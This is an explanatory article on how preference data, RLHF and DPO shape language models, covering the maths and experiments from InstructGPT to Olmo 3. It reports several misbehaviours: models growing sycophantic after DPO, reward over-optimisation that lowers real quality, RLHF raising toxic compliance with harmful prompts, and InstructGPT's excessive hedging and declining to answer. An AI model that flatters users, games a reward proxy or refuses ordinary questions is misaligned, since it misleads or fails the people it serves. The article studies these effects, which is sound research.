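# Does learning from human preferences matter for tuning large language models? The evidence and the theory

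## Preference data and how a language model is trained on it

Preference data are records of judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on these records late in the process, once a model can write fluent text and answer questions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

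A preference record contains a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator (a person or a model) preferred to the other. The researcher Nathan Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the answer about Rayleigh scattering. The record doesn't include how much better that answer is or why the annotator chose it. The preferred answer in a pair is also not necessarily correct, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

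To make such records, a developer usually takes a set of prompts, samples two or more answers to each from a model (often the model being trained or a close relative), and shows them side by side to annotators. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI sent each prompt with four candidate texts to workers at the labelling company Scale AI, who picked the best. Offering four let the workers compare more answers for each prompt they read. The researchers gave them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Other projects ask annotators for a graded verdict, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales and notes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a plain win or loss before training.

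In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of a person. In the public dataset UltraFeedback, for instance, a model scored each answer, and preference pairs are made by matching the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Developers can also create pairs without a judge. For example, they can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as the preferred answer to the stricter prompt.

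### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The model gains nearly all of its knowledge and fluency at this stage, but what it has learned to do is continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then keeps going, with text about the governor of Florida and John McCain.

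Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. After this stage, the model responds to prompts with answers. The training raises the probability of the demonstrated text, but it includes no examples of text to avoid.

In the preference stage, annotators compare whole answers sampled from the model or from similar models, and training shifts probability from the kind of answer they reject towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT made SFT followed by RLHF the standard recipe in 2022.

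Where a program can check the answer, many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a mathematics problem, a program compares its result with the known solution, and the reward depends on whether the two match. The name comes from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 project of 2024, which used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RLVR prompts. RLVR needs no annotator, but it doesn't suit tasks such as writing a tactful letter of condolence, because no program can check the result. Developers now run the training stages in several orders and can also interleave them.

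### From comparisons to a score

Annotators disagree. Ziegler and colleagues expected this even among people who understand the task alike and try to be consistent, particularly when the two answers are similar. A mathematical account of preference data therefore has to deal in probabilities, and the usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

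P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference in points between two players to predict how often one beats the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same comparison.

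Under this formula, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether both answers were good or both were poor. The formula also gives each answer a single reward, so an average annotator who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c, and the gap in reward between a and c must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The size of a gap depends only on how often annotators disagree. If 73% of them choose a over b, the gap is about 1, whether they cared a great deal or hardly at all. Real annotators also make mistakes however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

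A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, adding a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. They fit it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs,

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31, and if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. The trained network can score answers that no annotator has seen.

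### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to adjust the language model until its answers score as high as possible. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, π, a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Unrestrained maximising goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on answers resembling those it learned from. So the standard objective adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT:

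maximise the average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The term KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty for language models in 2019 to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and to preserve variety in the answers. In their style tasks, annotators judged only the style of a passage, so the penalty also helped define the task by keeping the text coherent and on topic.

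This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers y, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let π_opt be the policy on the right-hand side. For any policy π, combining the reward and the penalty into one average shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

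For example, suppose there are two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.5. The better answer gets weight 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the worse one 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing by the total of 4.19 gives the better answer a probability of 88% and the worse one 12%. This policy scores 0.72 on the objective. Always giving the better answer would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.35, for a score of 0.65, while staying with the reference model would score 0.50. Raising β to 1 lowers the better answer's probability to 73%, the same rate at which Bradley-Terry annotators would choose it.

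The reference model matters as much as the reward. If β stays at 0.5 but the reference model gives the better answer a probability of only 1%, the optimal policy gives it 7%. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it, because the formula only redistributes probability among answers the reference model could already produce.

Nobody can compute the formula directly for a real model, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and even passages of 24 tokens allow more than 10^112 texts. RLHF therefore approximates the solution by trial and error. Over many rounds, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

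### Skipping the reward model

There is a way round both Z(x) and the trial and error, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same solution. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So a policy that is optimal for some reward reveals that reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term cancels:

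P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)))

Every quantity left in the expression is one that a language model can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy in training in the place of π and fits it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model, by minimising

−log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

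We can check this against the two-answer example. The policy gave the answers probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the reference gave each 50%, so the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 1, which matches the reward gap we started with.

At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. A pair misordered by 1 point gets a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for a pair ordered correctly by 1 point. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*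 (2025) points out that the loss already includes the KL constraint through the reference model, so there is no separate penalty to compute.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference model assigns every answer some probability, each reward function, up to that prompt-only term, corresponds to exactly one policy. This result applies to ideal optima over all possible policies. A real network fitted to a finite set of pairs may end up with a different policy than RLHF would produce, and the two methods use different answers during training. DPO in its basic form trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs. RLHF with PPO trains online, sampling new answers from the policy as it changes and scoring them with the reward model, though the reward model may itself be trained on a fixed set of human comparisons.

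### Where the method came from

The approach began with tasks that did not involve language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a neural network's rewards to those choices, while training the agent to maximise the network's current estimate of the reward. They built on earlier work that learned from rankings in much simpler settings, and scaled it up to modern deep networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

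Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues, several of whom had been on the earlier team, applied the method to text. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles. Their work already included the reward model, the KL penalty and the choice between offline and online data collection.

### What "important" can mean

Lambert calls preference data "the engine of preference fine-tuning", which is hard to dispute but settles little. The claim that preference data matter for language models can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

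The modest claim is that a preference stage improves a model. One can test this by comparing an SFT model before and after the stage. But the stage adds data and computation as well as preferences, so a fair baseline would be the same SFT model trained further on the chosen answers alone. If this baseline did as well as the preference-trained model, the stage would still have helped, but the rejected answers would have contributed nothing.

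A stronger claim is that comparisons do something that demonstrations or ratings (scores given to single answers on an absolute scale) cannot. The usual argument for comparisons over demonstrations is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This argument is weaker when a stronger model can write good demonstrations cheaply. The argument for comparisons over ratings is that people may not rate reliably. Ziegler and colleagues reported that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in their early experiments. But reliable ratings carry more information than a ranking, since the scores determine the order and can't be recovered from it. Much of the case for comparisons is therefore that they are easier to collect and less noisy, which doesn't show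 that demonstrations or ratings cannot do the same job, and these advantages could vary between annotators.

The third claim is that the judge must be human. The name RLHF suggests this, though Lambert says that much of the feedback now comes from AI. This claim could be false even if the other two are true, because a preference stage might be indispensable, and comparisons the best data for it, even if a model made all the comparisons. The distinction between human and AI judges is also not sharp, because a model may have learned to judge answers partly from human preferences, and it often applies criteria that a person wrote. If such a judge did as well as paid contractors, developers could do without the contractors, but we still wouldn't know how much its verdicts depend on earlier human comparisons.

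## Experiments that add a preference stage to training

To test whether preference data improve a model, researchers can take one that has finished SFT, put it through a preference stage, and ask people which version's answers they like better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) for a single task, summarising Reddit posts.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

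The researchers gathered 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. They fine-tuned models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to reproduce those summaries, which gave them SFT baselines. Paid annotators then made about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries. The researchers fitted reward models to these comparisons and used PPO with a KL penalty to train the SFT models against the reward models.

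In the main test, annotators compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the preference-trained 1.3B model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. For the preference-trained 6.7B model, the figure was roughly 70%. Annotators also gave 45% of its summaries full marks on a seven-point scale, compared with 20% of the 6.7B SFT model's summaries and 23% of the posters'.

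The preference-trained models therefore outperformed the people whose summaries they had first learned to imitate. This is less surprising given that the demonstrations were casual summaries by Reddit users, whereas the comparisons came from annotators whom the researchers had trained and monitored. A fairer test would have paid the same annotators to spend a similar number of hours writing good summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they did not run that baseline because it was prohibitively expensive.

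The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries. To estimate how much length affected the preferences, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each preference from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then set the length term to zero. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between preference training and SFT at 6.7B. Without the effect of length, annotators would still have preferred the 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

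A smaller experiment in the same paper better separates the effect of the preference data from the effect of extra training. The researchers sampled many summaries of each post from the 1.3B SFT model and kept the one that scored highest on some measure. The model never changed, so only the measure differed between runs. One measure was a reward model, and another was ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As the number of samples grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower quality, than selection by a reward model. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons about good summaries that word overlap doesn't measure.

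As a weaker KL penalty allowed stronger optimisation, annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their judgements. A preference stage can therefore make a model worse if developers optimise too strongly, and an experiment that finds no benefit may have used the wrong penalty strength.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues moved from one task to the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's service. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. They trained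 versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The best-known result is that annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3. But that GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, so the result reflects the combined effect of the demonstrations and the preference data. A more useful comparison here is with the SFT baseline, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. The researchers trained this baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations and picked the final version by its reward-model score, so it was a strong baseline and had already benefited slightly from the preference data. The RLHF runs, however, started from a separate SFT model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in.

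The preference stage raised some standard benchmark scores and lowered others. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175B models. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures the overlap between a model's translation and a reference translation. The last column shows the version the researchers called InstructGPT, which they trained by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF stage.

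| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another (% correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
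| QuAC: a series of questions about a passage (F1) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Compared with SFT, plain RLHF gained 48 points on TruthfulQA and 13 on RTE, but lost 14 on SQuADv2, 11 on QuAC and 13 on translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". The pretraining updates recovered most of them while barely reducing annotators' preference for the model's outputs. In tests on the 1.3B model, tightening the KL penalty alone still left losses, even at a hundred times the default.

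It is not always clear which stage caused a loss. In the table, most of the loss on DROP happened during SFT. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3 (35.9 against 35.3) and the plain RLHF model fell to 27.8, so the whole loss came at the preference stage. The gain on TruthfulQA also depends on the prompt. The table uses a prompt with six sample questions and answers. When the researchers instead told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the share of true and informative answers rose only from 26% after SFT to 38% after RLHF, partly because the RLHF model often declined to answer.

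The preference stage also made the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. When prompted to write biased and offensive text, the model produced output with an average toxicity score of 0.26 after SFT and 0.43 after RLHF, on a scale from 0 to 1. When prompted to write respectful text, it scored about the same after both stages.

### A thousand demonstrations and no preference stage

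A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They were testing what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, and a large preference dataset would add little.

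Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of its comparisons and Claude's in the remaining 54%.

So a strong pretrained model with a thousand good demonstrations could beat at least one model with RLHF, which was surprising in 2023. But the comparisons don't show that a preference stage adds nothing. DaVinci003, Claude and GPT-4 differed from LIMA in their pretraining, their fine-tuning data and often their size, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a preference stage would improve LIMA. The only rival built on the same pretrained model was a version of Alpaca with 52,000 demonstrations. LIMA usually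 beat it, which is good evidence that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their quantity, but that comparison did not test preference training.

LIMA's training data also reflected some human preferences, in the form of readers' votes. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 were highly scored answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and another 150 were chosen from the most upvoted posts on a Reddit writing forum. The training left out the lower-rated texts, so LIMA suggests that selecting good answers can improve a model considerably even when it isn't trained on the bad ones.

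The study also provides little evidence about reliability, since each model gave one answer per prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. In 6 of 10 live conversations, it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. Adding just 30 example dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well.

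InstructGPT's large gain on TruthfulQA is consistent with the hypothesis. GPT-3 may already have contained the right answers but repeated popular misconceptions because they were a likely continuation of the text. In that case, the preference stage changed which answers the model gave without adding any facts. A preference stage would therefore still be useful even if the hypothesis were true.

### New inputs and less varied outputs

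If SFT mainly teaches a model to copy a particular kind of text, the model might do badly when the inputs change. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having their Reddit-trained models summarise news articles. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave the 6.7B SFT model an average of 4.41, below the 4.60 they gave the pretrained model, which was only given some good summaries in its prompt. The preference-trained model scored 5.25, close to the 5.40 of a model fine-tuned on news summaries.

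Length explains some of this too. The preference-trained model's news summaries averaged 175 characters, against 127 for the SFT model. The paper estimates that an extra 100 characters added between 0.38 and 0.87 points for these two models, so length would account for roughly a fifth to a half of the gap. The rest suggests that preference training on one kind of text carried over to another better than imitation did. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. This is weaker evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues illustrated it with selected examples and did not measure it.

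RLHF usually makes a model's answers less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that models after RLHF spread their probability over fewer answers, and that they may lose calibration, meaning that their probabilities no longer match how often they are right. We would expect both effects from the standard RLHF objective, because its optimal policy shifts probability towards high-reward answers, as in the earlier two-answer example. This shift helps when one answer really is better, but hurts when somebody wants ten different ideas for a story. Because of it, the final probabilities also partly reflect what annotators liked. The survey found no comprehensive comparison of how SFT and RLHF models change with scale, so it is hard to say whether either effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

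### Open recipes with a checkpoint after each stage

Only OpenAI could inspect its models between training stages, but several open projects now release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked changes from stage to stage in three of these models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Both OLMo models follow the order that Tülu 3 set in 2024, which is SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus runs reinforcement learning before DPO, so a before-and-after comparison of its preference stage starts from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also has a version made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, with no SFT.

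The preference stage of *Olmo 3* (2025) is small next to its SFT stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeated the recipe except for RLVR, used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The pairs cover much more than tone. About 27,000 come from four mathematics datasets, 42,000 concern precise instructions, and 30,000 use prompts from real conversations with chatbots. If a model gets better at mathematics during this stage, the cause may simply be the additional mathematics data.

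Sycophancy clearly increases at this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with a user's mistaken claim. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the later RLVR stage did not undo the increase. The study then split up the preference data and trained the SFT model on each part separately. Training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophancy than training on "delta learning" pairs, which match an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model.

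This result complicates the explanation that models become sycophantic because annotators reward answers that agree with them. No annotator compared the answers in the delta-learning pairs. The developers labelled the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as the winner and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the loser. Some difference between the two models' answers must have made Olmo 3 more sycophantic, and comparing the model only before and after DPO could not have separated that effect from the judge's influence.

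The size of a stage's effect also depends on how carefully developers tune it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each training step) than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1. With the older settings, the developers might have underestimated how much SFT or DPO can improve OLMo 2. They also found that RLVR improved the model further after the preference stage.

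### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

A preference stage can add considerable data and computation to training. OpenAI used about twelve times as much computation for the RLHF training of the 175B InstructGPT as for the SFT baseline, though both amounts were tiny compared with pretraining. Its contractors ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for. Perhaps putting comparable extra resources into demonstrations would have worked just as well.

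Some evidence suggests that more demonstrations would not have helped much. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT's grades for its answers stayed flat. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and both models did worse than the SFT baseline with its 13,000 prompts. But the first test added more of the same material, and the second used tasks unlike the requests customers sent. Neither test shows what would happen if developers spent the extra money on excellent demonstrations for the right prompts.

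Olmo 3 has a related problem. The preferred answers in most of its preference pairs come from a model several times larger than Olmo 3 7B, so they may be better than anything the smaller model would write. An improvement after DPO could come just from learning to imitate those answers.

The judges' preference for length is another difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators gave the first three sentences of a news article an average score of 6.23 out of 7 as a summary. The published highlights scored 5.54, and no trained model reached 6. The opening sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights, and the researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length. But when the researchers reread the cases with the widest gaps, they mostly agreed with the annotators, because many of the highlights left out a key point or included facts that were not in the article.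 Longer answers can be better, so correcting for length may remove real quality along with the bias. The reward model favored length more than people did. When an annotator had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

A model can pick up other tastes from its judges. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

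Both OpenAI studies also drew their training comparisons and main evaluations from the same pool of annotators. A high win rate therefore shows that the model learned what those people like, which may not be what other users want. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. But both groups came through the same hiring companies, so they may well have shared the same tastes.

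## Experiments on what a pair of answers teaches

If a model learned only from the better answer in each pair, developers could discard the worse one and use the better one as a demonstration. Researchers can test this by using pairs in which even the better answer is too weak to be worth imitating, so that any improvement has to come from the contrast between the two. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

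### Answers not worth imitating

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers removed answers from any model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3B model started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

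The 8.4-point gap between the two methods is much larger than DPO's 0.6-point gain over the untrained model. Some of the gap may come from DPO's reference model, which limits how far training can move a good model towards bad answers. To show that the model learns from the contrast itself, an experiment also has to change which answer is marked as preferred.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and those of a 3B model from the same family as the rejected ones, so the 8B model never saw a chosen answer better than it could already write. DPO raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. Which answer was marked as chosen therefore mattered, though a gain of 0.4 points would be weak evidence on its own.

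The effect was far larger when the researchers defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, the model wrote 6.1.

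The model learned that more headings are better and went well past its examples, since no answer in the three-over-two pairs had more than three. In one sample answer it put nearly every word in bold. This is a success by the experiment's definition of quality, but readers would not want such an answer. A pair shows which direction is better but does not show how far to go. Demonstrations do not set a precise target either, since SFT on answers with nine headings produced answers with an average of 24.6.

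### Replacing a strong judge with model size

The fourth experiment tested whether weak pairs could replace the preference data in a full training recipe. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8B SFT model. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, assuming that the larger model's answer was better.

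The table compares the SFT model, before and after DPO, with the small Qwen 2.5 models that wrote the chosen answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judges a model's answers to be better than those of a fixed baseline model, with a correction for length.

| Test | SFT model | Qwen 1.5B alone | After DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | Qwen 3B alone | After DPO, 3B over 1.5B | After DPO, Tülu 3 pairs |
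|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models matched the Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point lead means little, especially because the researchers reported the best of five random seeds, as Tülu 3 did. They got a similar result starting from OLMo 2 7B, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

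Qwen 3B is weak only in a qualified sense, since it is about level with the SFT model on average and twice as good on MATH. Imitation could therefore explain some of the improvement on MATH. The pairs with chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B are a harder test, because that model is clearly worse than the SFT model on MMLU, GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. Training on its answers still improved all three scores.

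No person judged any of these pairs. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the best set, its labels matched the model-size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from model size alone. In the heading experiment, a program counted the headings. These results support comparisons as a format for training data, but they give no reason to think that the judge must be human. Human judgements may still have influenced the results indirectly, because the small models had already been fine-tuned.

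The approach also seems to work for longer reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compared DPO on two sets of pairs. In the first, the preferred answer came from a 7B reasoning model and the rejected answer from a 3B one. In the second, both answers came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and a program had marked the preferred one right and the other wrong. Both sets improved the starting model's reasoning scores, to similar levels.

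### How two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved that this can happen in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input x is a list of random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if the weighted sum θ*·x is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A student and two teachers are classifiers with their own weights. Because the inputs are drawn from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*, falling from 100% at an angle of zero to 50% at a right angle.

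For each input, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers the probability of the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, its weights move in the direction

θ_better − θ_worse

where both vectors have length 1.

Suppose each input has two numbers and only the first matters, so θ* = (1, 0). The student has weights (0.8, 0.6) and is right 80% of the time. The better teacher has weights (0.6, 0.8) and is right 70% of the time. The worse teacher has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the irrelevant number and is right 50% of the time.

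Imitating either teacher makes the student worse. Adding the better teacher's vector to the student's gives (1.4, 1.4) and an accuracy of 75%, and adding the worse teacher's gives (0.8, 1.6) and 65%. But adding the difference between the teachers, (0.6, −0.2), gives (1.4, 0.4) and 91%. Both teachers put too much weight on the second number, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared mistake.

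Adding the difference three times gives weights of (2.6, 0), which have 100% accuracy. If training continues, the second weight turns negative and accuracy falls back towards 90%. The student can overshoot here too, so the theorem specifies how long to train.

A better teacher and a worse one do not always help. If the worse teacher's weights were (0, −1), it would still be right half the time, but the difference would be (0.6, 1.8) and the student's accuracy would fall to 67%. The theorem's condition for improvement is

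(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

Each α is the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and θ*. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing error. The left side is 0.216 in both examples, while the right side is −0.096 when the pair helps and 0.864 when it hurts.

When inputs have many dimensions, randomly chosen errors rarely overlap much. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs would help once the inputs have more than 2,000 dimensions. But the mistakes of real language models are not random, since the models learn from similar text. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no sigmoid and no reference model. It shows how a student can learn from two weak teachers,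 but developers can't use it to predict which pairs of models will work.

### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

A developer who has only demonstrations can still create pairs. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DITTO, which starts from fewer than ten pieces of a person's writing. After a short round of SFT on them, the model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's text to its own. The process then repeats with new answers from the model. In a tenth of the pairs, an answer from a later version of the model is preferred to one from an earlier version, on the assumption that the model has improved.

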